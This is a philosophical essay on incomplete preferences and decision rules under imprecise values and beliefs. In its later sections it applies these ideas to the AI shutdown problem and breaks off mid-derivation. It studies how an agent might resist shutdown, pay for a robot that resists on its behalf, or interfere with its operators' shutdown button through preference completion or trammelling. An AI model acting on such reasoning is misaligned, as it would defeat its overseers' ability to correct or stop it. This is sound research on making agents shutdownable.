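The dry bet is worth taking if p is below 3/5, and the rain bet if p is above 2/5, so an agent with a precise probability will take at least one of them. But if an agent's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%, the dry bet is worth between -$5 and $12.50, and the rain bet between -$7.50 and $10. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to one bet at a time, permit the agent to refuse each. It may end up with nothing when taking both would have earned it $5. Elga finds this plainly irrational, but says he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

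Refusing the dry bet makes sense if rain is likely, and refusing the rain bet makes sense if rain is unlikely, but no single probability supports both refusals. The career example has the same structure, because u2 favors swapping A for B and u1 favors swapping B for A-.

Elga looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still permits refusing the rain bet when it is the only one on offer. Under one candidate, acting narrows the agent's probabilities by removing those on which the action was a mistake. An agent that refuses the dry bet would then have probabilities from 60% to 80%. At those probabilities the rain bet is worth between $5 and $10, so the agent accepts it.

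Elga objects that the narrowing proposal requires people to change their opinions without new evidence. Someone unsure about the weather could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that isn't waterproof. On this proposal, putting on the poncho would make them confident that it will rain, and putting on the jacket would make them confident that it won't. But they have learned only what they are wearing, which is no evidence about the weather.

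He also argues against rules that require an agent to follow a plan or to avoid bad sequences of actions, as Caprice does. His example is Sally, who has imprecise beliefs about rain and cares only about money. In one situation, she has refused the dry bet and now faces the rain bet. In the other, the rain bet is the only bet she ever faces. Her beliefs and the rain bet's possible payoffs are the same in both, so Elga argues that rationality cannot require her to accept it in one and allow her to refuse it in the other. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, calls this constraint Separability.

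### Replies to Elga

Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (2014) that the agent decides about the dry bet before the rain bet, so it never chooses directly between taking both and refusing both. Taking both is better whatever the weather, but that alone does not make refusing both irrational. Similarly, the recruiter never offers a direct choice between A and A-.

Chandler also proposes a weaker principle than Elga's. It requires an agent to take at least one bet only if the agent knows its own beliefs and is certain that its beliefs about rain will not change, that it will choose rationally, and that it will remember its earlier choice. He proves that an agent using the worst-case test satisfies this principle.

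In Elga's example, the agent works backward from the rain bet. If it has already taken the dry bet, adding the rain bet guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a worst case of -$5, so the agent will add it. If it has refused the dry bet, the rain bet has a worst case of -$7.50, so the agent will refuse it too. Taking the dry bet therefore leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so the agent takes both bets.

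Elga had already accepted, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), that his argument does not defeat the worst-case test. He added that the test has other surprising results, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

Maximality and E-admissibility violate even Chandler's weaker principle. Suppose an agent has two probability functions, one that gives rain probability 1 and one that gives it probability 0, and expects to toss a coin to decide whether to take the rain bet. On the first function, refusing the dry bet has an expected value of $7.50 and taking it has an expected value of -$2.50. E-admissibility therefore permits refusing the dry bet, and afterwards it also permits refusing the rain bet.

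Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that people with imprecise beliefs generally cannot work backward. Someone with no precise probability for a claim might accept or refuse many bets on it on a whim, so neither they nor an observer can predict what they will do. If she is right, the same problem affects a person who hopes to avoid A- by foreseeing how they will respond to the recruiter. An agent that always follows the worst-case test can predict its own choices, but Mahtani doubts that the people whom imprecise probabilities are supposed to represent behave this way.

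Mahtani gives a separate objection to narrowing. At ten o'clock a bookmaker offers you two tickets, priced at 50 and 51 cents, that each pay $1 if some claim is true. You accept both on a whim. The betting slips blow away, the bookmaker cancels the bets, and at five past ten he offers the same tickets again. She thinks you might reasonably refuse both this time. Narrowing forbids this, because accepting the 51-cent ticket removed every probability below 51%.

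The restriction on sharpenings can avoid this problem because it needs to apply only while A is unavailable. If the recruiter cancels the swap and the person has A again, every rule forbids trading it for A-, so no restriction is necessary.

Sud proposes a purely forward-looking rule. An agent should choose now so that, whatever it does later, the sequence of choices it completes will be best under at least one of its probability functions. In Elga's case it should take the dry bet, since either taking or refusing the rain bet is then acceptable. In the career example, someone who knows that A- is coming should keep A, and need not know whether the recruiter will offer a sharpening in between.

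This protection fails when no first step is safe. Suppose the person must choose between two agencies. The first will offer A and a slightly worse musical career, B-, worth -1 under u1 and 9 under u2. The second will offer B and A-. With both functions in their set, the person might end up with B- at the first agency or A- at the second, and each is worse under both functions than a career the other agency offered. Sud concludes that his rule works only in a limited range of cases, and that a more elaborate version of Elga's puzzle still threatens imprecise beliefs. Narrowing does solve the agency case. Choosing the first agency makes sense only under u1, so the person would then drop u2 and take A.

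Seamus Bradley's *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* (2018) identifies a problem with tying choices to a single probability function. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", since they know the odds for red and "not red". No single probability function supports both preferences. Bradley shows that Sud's rule cannot justify this pattern when the choices come one after the other, and neither can rules by Sarah Moss and Susanna Rinard that, like Sud's, keep an agent from refusing both of Elga's bets.

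Narrowing has the same limitation. Someone who bets on red keeps only the functions that give blue a probability of one third or less, and these all make "not blue" at least as likely as "not red". Bradley's objection matters because aversion to unknown odds is one of the usual reasons for introducing imprecise probabilities.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's premise that a rational agent must take at least one bet. They argue that an agent should make the best decision it can at each point, and that it can't act on the fact that some other sequence would have been better. On their view, a rule that merely permits refusing both bets is acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, they also point out that Elga's argument, if it worked, would equally show that no goods are incommensurable,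 which the entry describes as too strong a conclusion. Someone like Gustafsson, who already thinks gaps in preferences are irrational, would accept it.

I think Bradley and Steele are right that each refusal can be reasonable on its own. But the agent in Elga's example knows about both bets before it decides on either, so it can easily foresee and avoid the loss. That gives it a reason to adopt some policy against refusing both, even if violating the policy would not be irrational.

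### From beliefs to values

Much of this debate applies to values. In both cases, each step is best under some function, but no single function supports the whole sequence, and the agent never has to choose between the better and worse outcomes. For values, the defence based on the worst-case test must also assume that u1 and u2 share a scale.

Chandler's proof also assumes that the agent is certain its beliefs about rain won't change between the bets. An agent that might accept a sharpening between trades doesn't meet the corresponding condition for values. It would have to predict which functions it will have later as well as how it will choose with them.

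Elga's poncho objection is harder to apply to values. Beliefs about rain should follow the evidence, and a choice of clothes isn't evidence about the weather. If there is a fact about which career is better and the person is unsure of it, dropping u1 after choosing music is just as unjustified. But if there is no such fact, dropping u1 doesn't contradict any evidence, and it might even count as making up one's mind.

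The argument about Sally has more force when applied to values, at least as an objection to the restriction on sharpenings. Like DSM, the restriction treats two musicians with the same values and options differently if only one of them ever gave up A. The stronger version, which drops u1 at the time of the swap, avoids this problem because the two musicians would then have different values. An agent has to choose between a rule that treats identical situations differently and a rule that changes the agent's values because of what the agent has done.

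Elga's assumption that opinions stay fixed between the bets also matters. Suppose someone refuses the dry bet because rain seems likely, then hears a reliable forecast of sunshine and refuses the rain bet. They have passed up $5, but not irrationally. Similarly, someone might give up law for music, find after a year that they dislike performing, and take A- because it is now the best job they can get. The recruiter's victim ends up with the same job, but the recruiter chose the sharpening to make the trade, and the victim learned nothing. The restriction on sharpenings does not distinguish the two cases, so it prevents the recruiter from exploiting the agent but also prevents the disappointed musician from concluding that giving up law was a mistake.

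## The argument that such agents will complete their own preferences

In the examples so far, someone else proposed each sharpening. An agent that can modify itself does not have to wait for a proposal, and some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to remove the gaps in their own preferences. If that happens, plans that rely on those gaps to keep AI agents under human control would fail.

### Preferential gaps and shutdown

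Thornley's plan is to train agents that have no preference between shorter and longer lives, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In his 2025 paper he calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), and agents that satisfy it POST-agents.

These gaps are wider than the one between law and music, because no improvement, however large, makes a POST-agent prefer a long life to a short one. Thornley cites two theorems, one his own and one by Nate Soares and colleagues, showing that under mild conditions an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down, because to lack one it would have to be exactly indifferent.

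Thornley illustrates the proposal with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The agent can either allow shutdown or give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 |

An agent that maximizes its expected number of paperclips will resist shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing it yields 1.2. Thornley argues that a POST-agent will allow shutdown. Allowing it yields one more paperclip than resisting, whether shutdown comes early or late, and the only other difference is the odds of an early shutdown. Under his principle against costly shifts, an agent that has no preference between early and late shutdown won't give up paperclips to change those odds, a property he calls Neutrality.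 Neutrality applies only if resisting uses some of the agent's resources, such as time, energy or computing power, which he expects in nearly every case.

If the agent later completed its preferences by valuing every paperclip equally, however long the agent runs, it would switch from allowing shutdown to resisting it.

A set of value functions is not enough to produce Neutrality. Suppose each function counts a late shutdown as worth c extra paperclips, and the set contains every positive and negative c. Then adding paperclips to an early or a late shutdown never makes every function rank it above the other. Resisting is better than allowing when c is above -0.75 and worse when c is below that, so maximality permits both.

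Neutrality and gaps this wide together violate Independence. Suppose two lotteries both include a 10% chance of a short life with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a long life with three. The remaining 80% goes to the short life with one paperclip in the first lottery and to a long life with two in the second. Both lotteries yield one paperclip if the life is short, but if it is long, the first yields three and the second about 2.1 on average. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to prefer the first lottery. Independence would then require it to prefer a short life with one paperclip to a long life with two, which POST forbids.

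Developers would also have to deliberately train agents to have preference gaps. In standard reinforcement learning, where the agent can always tell what state it is in, at least one optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state. A fully trained agent may follow such a policy, and on Thornley's definition it would then have complete preferences. His method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. He reports that the method worked in simple agents.

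*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes later work by Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley. They train agents that move around a small grid, collect coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. They score an agent's neutrality, which is highest when every possible game length is equally likely, and its usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could expect to collect in a game of each length. These experiments test whether training can create gaps in an agent's preferences, but not whether a more capable agent would keep them.

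### The pizza example

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with gaps in its preferences would complete them. Wentworth had earlier proposed that such an agent resembles a committee of expected utility maximizers, each with a veto, and he had seen no reason for the committee to change. The later post argues that the members would do better, by their own standards, if they signed a contract with each other.

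Their committee is John and David themselves, who have to share a pizza.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They receive random offers to exchange their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. This is the veto rule with two utility functions. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of these. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when they include such a trio. No single utility function fits the trio, as with any preferential gap.

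Suppose the pair starts with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and then gets one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy, and if they have anchovy, the offer is pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David vetoes the second, so they keep what they started with.

Before they know which pizza they will start with, John can promise not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David can promise not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They then end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. Anchovy is as common as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both gain half a point on average.

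This contract can fail if one offer is rarer than the other. Suppose the pair is offered anchovy only a third of the time when they have mushroom, but is always offered pepperoni when they have anchovy. If they accept every offer, they rarely gain anchovy and often lose it, which leaves David worse off. They can fix this by accepting pepperoni only with probability 1/3. One sixth of the probability then moves from mushroom to anchovy, and another sixth from anchovy to pepperoni.

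| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contract, both offers certain | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Same contract, offer of anchovy rare | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1.83 | 2.33 |
| Randomized contract, offer of anchovy rare | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.17 | 1.67 |

The method works more generally. Trading mushroom for anchovy more often makes anchovy more common, and trading anchovy for pepperoni more often makes it less common. The pair can therefore accept one of these trades with probability 1 and choose the probability of accepting the other so that the effects cancel.

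Wentworth and Lorell then show that preferences without strong incompleteness fit a utility function. They put options into groups so that the agent has no preference within a group. If the agent prefers one member of a group to one member of another, it must prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second, because otherwise some trio of options would be strongly incomplete. Ranking the groups gives each option a utility. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since some contract always improves on them, and that only the preferences of a utility maximizer are stable. They regard this as bad news for proposals like Thornley's.

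If the value set contains the average of the two members' functions, the contract in which both give up their vetoes has the same effect as sharpening to that average. The average rates mushroom 1.5, anchovy 2 and pepperoni 2.5. The randomized contract has a smaller effect. David keeps his veto two thirds of the time, so the pair comes to prefer anchovy to mushroom but still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell can treat this lack of preference as a tie because their list has only five pizzas. If we added pepperoni with olives, which both members prefer to plain pepperoni but David still ranks below anchovy, the lack of preference would be a preferential gap, and the pair would need another contract.

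### Whether an agent that plans would gain anything

Thornley replied in a comment that the argument covers only one decision rule. The pair loses out because it vetoes each exchange separately. Under Caprice, a pair that has mushroom and knows it can get anchovy and then pepperoni will make both exchanges even without the contract, because both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell had noticed part of the problem. Their committee ignores the future when it trades but considers it when it signs contracts. They suggest that a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution or training, might set the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

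Thornley thinks this changes the conclusion. An agent that foresees the exchanges can use Caprice, and an agent that doesn't foresee them won't know that it missed pepperoni, so the loss gives it no reason to change. The remaining possibility is that a designer completes the agent's preferences, but a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can decide not to. He concedes that ordinary training might make it difficult to keep the preferences incomplete.

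But foresight alone isn't enough, since a person who looks ahead but follows the veto rule still misses A+ in the sweetening pump. Caprice works because it settles the whole sequence of choices at once. In the pizza example it has the same effect as the contract, but the contract also commits the pair in later choices between the same pizzas. Caprice leaves a preference gap open wherever the gap doesn't cause a loss, so a POST-agent could use it without acquiring a preference between long and short lives.

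Thornley also argues that a far-sighted designer may have nothing to gain from completing a short-sighted agent's preferences. Suppose the agent first chooses between A, the legal career, and B, the musical career. In one pump, choosing B leads to an offer of A+. In another, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, a better-paid musical career worth 1 under u1 and 11 under u2. The two pumps are equally likely. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of ending with something worse than it could have had is

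0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

This chance is the same for every p, so committing the agent to A or to B does not reduce it. If the first pump had a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B would reduce the chance to 0.4. Thornley says that the designer could reduce it further only by making the agent far-sighted, and that the agent could then use Caprice.

The agent's expected value matters as well as its chance of such a loss. Suppose the pumps are equally likely and the agent tosses a coin at every gap, including the one between B and A+. It then expects 5.25 under u1 and 5.75 under u2. If the designer makes it rank A+ above B and B above A, it will choose B first and then accept A+ if offered, which raises these values to 5.5 and 6. Completing the agent's preferences is therefore an improvement under both functions, although the chance of a loss is still 0.5. But the designer could get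 the same improvement by making the agent always accept the better-paid career at the second step, even if it still tosses a coin between A and B.

### Offers the agent cannot foresee

Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will receive. A pair deciding whether to give up mushroom for anchovy doesn't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. He thinks Thornley's examples depend on small decision trees that represent the real world badly, because they implicitly give most possible trades a probability of zero. If a trade will never happen, completing the preference that governs it makes no difference. He expects completing preferences to be an improvement more often in a world with more opportunities to trade.

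Thornley extended his rule to uncertain offers. Suppose a person can swap A for B and then has a 50% chance of being offered A+. Swapping and planning to accept A+ is worth 5.5 under u1 and 6 under u2, while keeping A is worth 10 under u1 and 1 under u2. Neither option is better under both, so the person may keep A.

Another participant objected that keeping A is a mistake. If the offer comes, the person who swapped will have A+, which is better than A. If it doesn't come, they will have B, which is not worse than A. On this view, an agent should prefer a lottery whose result is better in some circumstances and worse in none.

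The objection treats options that the agent cannot rank as if they were equally good. Someone who swaps and gets no offer has lost a career that is ten points better under u1. Thornley accepts a weaker principle, which requires preferring one lottery to another if its result is at least as good in every circumstance and better in some. B's result is not at least as good as A's in every circumstance, so this principle permits keeping A.

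He supports this with an example in which a person cares about love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them. One function gives love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, and the other reverses the weights. Job A scores 0 for love and 10 for money, A+ scores 0 and 11, and B scores 10 and 0. A lottery with a 10% chance of A+ and a 90% chance of B has an average score of 9 for love and 1.1 for money. (Thornley's comment gives the money score as 0.11, but the slip doesn't affect his conclusion.) When love has the larger weight, the lottery is worth 5.84 and A is worth 4. When money does, the lottery is worth 4.26 and A is worth 6. The person therefore has a gap between A and the lottery, even though neither possible outcome of the lottery is worse than A.

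The stronger principle also leads to a cycle. In the table below, a coin toss decides the result of the two gambles. A- and B- are slightly worse versions of careers A and B, and the agent has a gap between every legal career and every musical one.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Music for certain | B | B |
| First gamble | B- | A+ |
| Law for certain | A | A |
| Second gamble | A- | B+ |

Music for certain is better than the first gamble on heads and not worse on tails, so the principle requires the agent to prefer music for certain to that gamble. By the same reasoning, the agent must prefer the first gamble to law for certain, law for certain to the second gamble, and the second gamble to music for certain. The objector suspected that Thornley had rearranged the chance events between comparisons, but the same coin toss determines the outcome of both gambles.

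In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson find a neater cycle using three gambles over three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

The stronger principle, which they call Strict Statewise Maximality, ranks G1 above G2, G2 above G3 and G3 above G1. But all three gambles give the same chances of the same careers, so an agent with a value set is indifferent between them. They reject the principle, which supports Thornley on this point, although they doubt that gaps are rational at all.

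The same participant developed a more careful version of the objection, which compares the overall chances of each result. If the person tosses a fair coin at every gap, they end with A half the time, B three eighths of the time and A+ one eighth of the time. If they instead swap A for B three quarters of the time and always accept A+, they end with A one quarter of the time and with B and A+ three eighths of the time each. The chance of B is the same, but a quarter of the probability has moved from A to A+. This change is better by 0.25 under both functions and has the same structure as the randomized contract.

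This shows that tossing a new coin at each gap is a mistake, but an agent can avoid it without closing its gaps. If it compares plans at the start, it will reject the plan of tossing a coin each time. It can still have no preference between keeping A and swapping with a plan to accept A+, and choose either. The objector eventually agreed that an agent that follows Caprice has nothing to gain from modifying itself.

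### Whether the contract is an improvement

The dispute so far has been about whether agents need the contract, but some philosophers could also deny that agents have to prefer it. If John and David start with mushroom, the contract gives them anchovy, which the pair does not prefer to mushroom. If they start with anchovy, it gives them pepperoni, which the pair does not prefer to anchovy. The pair therefore knows in advance that the contract will not give it a pizza it prefers to the one it starts with.

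Philosophers call cases with this structure opaque sweetening. In the version that Francis and Gustafsson discuss, one gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. The first gamble is worth 5 under u1 and 5.5 under u2, and the second is worth 6 and 6.5, so an agent with a value set must prefer the second. Anyone who accepts Stochastic Dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer a gamble that offers the same chances of better results, must also prefer it. But under Statewise Maximality, which several philosophers defend, an agent may lack a preference for one gamble over another if there is no state in which the agent prefers its result.

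One argument for Statewise Maximality is that we may defer to what we would prefer if we knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. We know that we won't be indifferent between them after the toss, but we should be indifferent before it. They also argue that even when we lack a preference between two careers, each has advantages that count when we compare gambles. Across the two sides of the coin, the advantages of law and music cancel and only the bonuses remain.

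Wentworth and Lorell may have identified an improvement on the veto rule. Lederman treats opaque sweetening as a different problem from his own. His principle of Negative Dominance doesn't block the pizza contract, because the pair prefers one of the contract's possible results, pepperoni, to one of the original results, mushroom.

Negative Dominance does block some other ways of completing preferences, such as the random sharpening that would let a person who uses the veto rule leave the orchestra post C. That person prefers neither A nor B to C, so under Negative Dominance they should not prefer a sharpening that leads to A or B. Lederman thinks averaging leaves out part of the structure of such gambles, because a person who wins a lot of one thing always does so at the expense of the other.

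Francis and Gustafsson also reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation, and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly should prefer the fixed package. But this person might not prefer it to either package the coin could give them. The example is persuasive because the fixed package is better than the coin toss's average in both respects. It has the same structure as Mira's coin flip, so people who find her preference baseless will have to explain why this one isn't.

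### Whether the argument applies to POST-agents

Thornley does not expect POST-agents to face many choices that involve a gap once developers deploy them. A competent agent never rules out shutdown at any particular time, so each of its available options gives some chance to every length of life. He shows that, under further conditions, the agent can rank all such options. For each option, it adds up the expected utilities given each length of life, ignoring how likely each length is. The agent still has gaps between lives of different lengths, but none of its available options guarantees a particular length. A contract like John and David's would then improve nothing, because it would complete preferences that don't govern any choice the agent will face.

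Even an agent that completed its preferences would not necessarily resist shutdown. Some writers on AI safety point out that a utility function can give weight to the agent's own actions, such as whether they are legal, or can cover only a narrow task. But Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where developers have failed to give an agent the values they intended, so they could not count on it to complete its preferences harmlessly.

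Violating Independence creates a different problem. Like the person who wanted to commit to a gamble in advance, an agent that does so may want to bind its later self. Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues. An agent that has made $2 will see a coin toss. On heads, it will make nothing more and shut down late. On tails, people will probably shut it down early, but if they don't, it will make another $3. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails.

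| | Chance of early shutdown | Average money if shutdown is early | Average money if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 40% | $2 | $2.50 |
| Robot | 10% | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot makes good news more common among the late shutdowns, so the agent prefers to build it if it can do so without giving anything up. After the coin lands tails, the agent itself would not give anything up to resist shutdown. It gains only by committing itself before it sees the result of the coin toss.

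Thornley thinks the cost of such commitments will usually deter the agent. If the robot cost $1, the averages would fall to $1 and $2.33, and the agent would not build it. But if a dollar counts equally in short and long lives, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents. Neutrality therefore gives a POST-agent a reason to arrange resistance to its own shutdown whenever the cost is low enough, even if it never fills a gap in its preferences.

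## Whether repeated choice makes the agent act as if its values were precise

An agent might lose its gaps without ever modifying itself. Someone who gives up the legal career A for the musical career B, and who follows Caprice or DSM, must then refuse A-, although their values don't rank B against A-. If every choice adds a restriction like this, the agent may eventually behave like one with a single utility function. Petersen coined the term trammelling for this shrinking of an agent's permissible options through repeated choice. Trammelling threatens Thornley's shutdown proposal as much as self-modification does, because a POST-agent that has come to act as if it preferred long lives would resist shutdown, whatever its underlying values.

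### Whether Caprice completes preferences one choice at a time

One reply to Thornley objected that Caprice completes the agent's preferences gradually. Whenever the agent makes a choice that its preferences leave open, the rule adds a new preference and any others that follow from it. On this view, the only reason the agent gains nothing by completing its preferences in advance is that it expects to complete them anyway.

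Thornley accepted much of this but replied that the agent's preferences become complete only after it has chosen from a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He said he was still working out the details.

He may have conceded too much. Under Caprice, a person who once chose B over A may still swap back to A or accept A+. The only career ruled out is A-, so their choice adds a preference for B over A- but not for B over A.

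Thornley gave an example of behaviour that Caprice allows and complete preferences seem to forbid. The agent trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then refuses to trade A for B+. If it were indifferent between A and B, it would have to accept B+. Another participant answered that an agent with one utility function might rank A highest and have planned the whole sequence, since it need not take the shortest route to A. Any single sequence of trades can fit a utility function, so evidence that Caprice allows behaviour that complete preferences forbid has to come from what the agent would do in several situations.

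### When the agent foresees its choices

In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs when the agent knows which choices it will face or can assign probabilities to them. He relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between the options an agent's preferences permit, the options they require, and the option the agent takes. Taking one permissible option does not make the others impermissible.

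Petersen imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the water, an observer can predict that it will end up there, but this does not show that it prefers water to hay. The souring pump works the same way. After the person swaps A for B, an observer can predict that they will refuse A-. But A- was never a permissible result, because A was available from the start. The person could permissibly end with A or B, and chose between them as freely as the mule chose its direction.

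If the agent had already given a further offer some probability, receiving it does not change which plans DSM permits, because a plan specifies what to do in every contingency.

Gaps also affect what an observer should predict. Petersen describes an agent that chooses between A and B+, then between A+ and B, and keeps both results. In the career example, the person might take one part-time post this year and another next year, with the values of the two posts adding up.

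| Posts | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and A+ | 21 | 3 |
| A and B | 10 | 11 |
| B+ and A+ | 12 | 13 |
| B+ and B | 1 | 21 |

Maximality excludes only the combination of A and B, which is worse under both functions than the combination of A+ and B+. No single utility function that ranks A+ above A and B+ above B can permit all three of the other combinations. It would have to rate A equal to B+ and A+ equal to B. Since B is worse than B+, A+ would then be worse than A, which contradicts the ranking. An observer who assumes complete preferences will therefore wrongly rule out something the person might do.

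The participant who raised the planned sequence accepted that gaps improve predictions but doubted that they help a designer, who might as well build an agent with complete preferences if it could have produced the same behaviour. This is a good objection if the designer cares about only one run of choices. But a designer who wants an agent that would pay neither to hasten its shutdown nor to delay it cares about how the agent would respond to two opposite offers.

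### When new choices appear without warning

An agent cannot plan for options it has never considered. Petersen gives the example of a person who takes a career to be final and then discovers that they can choose again. He extends DSM to such cases with a rule called Global-DSM. After a surprise, the agent may choose an option only if DSM permits it among the options now available and no option in the original decision, combined with the new choices the agent has reached, was strictly better.

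Global-DSM can produce trammelling. Suppose the person chooses B over A, believing the matter is closed, and then receives an unexpected offer of A-. Their preferences settle neither of these two separate decisions, but Global-DSM requires them to refuse A- because it is worse than A.

Petersen proves several results about how far repeated choice can make an agent act as if its values were precise. The proofs use comparability classes, which are groups of options that the agent can compare with each other but not with anything outside the group. All the results exclude chance events.

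| Result | Further assumptions | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 7 | The surprise brings new choices but no new options | Every choice that was open at the start |
| Proposition 8 | Transitive preferences | Any choice among options that the agent cannot compare with each other and that are not worse than any option whatsoever |
| Proposition 9 | Transitive preferences, and every option belongs to one comparability class | A choice among at least as many options as there are classes |
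| Corollary to Proposition 9 | Same as Proposition 9 | Whenever some of the best options in the classes are available, a choice among at least that many options |

Petersen also cites the bound on trammelling as Proposition 10 and describes it as an upper limit set by the number of classes. More exactly, the number of classes is a lower limit on how many options remain open.

A small example with two classes of options shows how many gaps repeated choice can remove. Suppose there are three grades of legal post and three of musical post. A legal post of grade g is worth 20 + g under u1 and g under u2, and a musical post of grade g is worth g under u1 and 20 + g under u2. The person prefers higher grades within each profession but has a gap between every legal post and every musical one, for nine gaps in total. The person does not foresee any of the offers below.

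| Event | Posts the rule may still permit | Pairs of legal and musical posts still open |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All six | 9 |
| Chooses music 2 over law 2 | Law 2, law 3, music 2, music 3 | 4 |
| Refuses law 3 | Law 3, music 2, music 3 | 2 |
| Accepts music 3 | Law 3, music 3 | 1 |

After these events, the person must refuse law 2 if they hold any musical post, although their values do not rank law 2 below music. Proposition 9 guarantees that the choice between law 3 and music 3 remains open however many further offers they receive, but the choice is no longer open for the other eight of the nine original pairs.

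Among these six posts, the person now acts like someone who is indifferent between law 3 and music 3 and prefers both to everything else. Only a new post could show the difference. If someone offered music 4 alongside law 3, an indifferent person would have to take music 4, while this person could still take law 3. So although Proposition 9 guarantees that some choice stays open, an observer may be unable to tell whether the reason is a gap or indifference.

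Proposition 9 also assumes that options fall into separate classes, but the original careers do not. With ten bonuses, the legal career is worth 20 under u1 and 11 under u2, which makes it better than both A and B, although A and B cannot be compared with each other. A POST-agent fits the assumption better, because improving one of two options it cannot compare never makes them comparable. But a deployed POST-agent chooses among lotteries over lives of many lengths, and one lottery can be better than two others that the agent cannot compare. Petersen expects his results to extend to chance events but has not proved this.

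### Permissible plans and actual conduct

Wentworth objected that Petersen had defined trammelling in a way that made his conclusion true but not useful. As Wentworth understands DSM, the agent somehow picks one permissible plan at the outset and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. He thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can predict which plan it will pick, because we would still call an agent trammelled if its preferences became complete over time in an unpredictable direction. On his view, the only difference under DSM is that the completion happens all at once, at the start.

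He added that only the agent's behavior matters for shutdown. Suppose an agent may permissibly choose either a plan in which people press its shutdown button or one in which they don't. It might pick either plan and then stop its operators from changing the outcome.

Petersen agreed that such an agent would be unsafe and that permissibility alone does not make an agent willing to shut down. He cares about permissibility because it identifies the outcomes among which the agent has no preference. If both early and late shutdown are permissible, the agent has no reason to move probability away from early shutdown, as it would if only late shutdown were permissible. Thornley's other conditions must then ensure that the agent does not interfere with the button.

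This answer only partly supports Thornley's proposal, because an agent with no reason to shift probability may also have no reason to refrain. Maximality permits a person who has A to pay for B, just as it permits them to pay for a sharpening. Petersen said he had not yet formally worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both DSM and Thornley's conditions.

Another participant pointed to the sweetening pump, where DSM requires someone with A to swap it for B. If people leave the button unpressed in A and A+ but press it in B, the agent must cause a press, at least for a while. Petersen replied that the agent may end with either B or A+ and has no reason to shift probability between them. He is right about the final result, but the first swap is still compulsory. DSM therefore protects the agent from loss by requiring a swap across a preference gap, which the designer wanted it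 not to make.

### Revealed preference gaps

Part of this disagreement came from two meanings of "preference". DSM takes a set of preferences as an input, but the agent's choices might reveal different ones. Petersen doubts that choices reveal much, since a person who takes A over B may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. Under uncertainty, the choice also depends on the person's beliefs. Wentworth answers that the right offers can narrow the possibilities enough.

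Wentworth developed this answer in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. An agent has a revealed preference gap if no complete set of preferences can represent its behaviour. To find one, an observer offers the agent costly switches. Suppose the agent will pay to move from A to A+, but will not pay to move in either direction between A and B or between A+ and B. As in the small-improvement argument, indifference cannot explain all of these refusals. Wentworth tests for a gap by what the agent will give up, whereas Thornley defines a gap by whether the agent chooses at random.

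The size of the costs matters. Let v be a single utility function that might explain the behaviour, and suppose that each switch costs f, whichever career the agent has. Then

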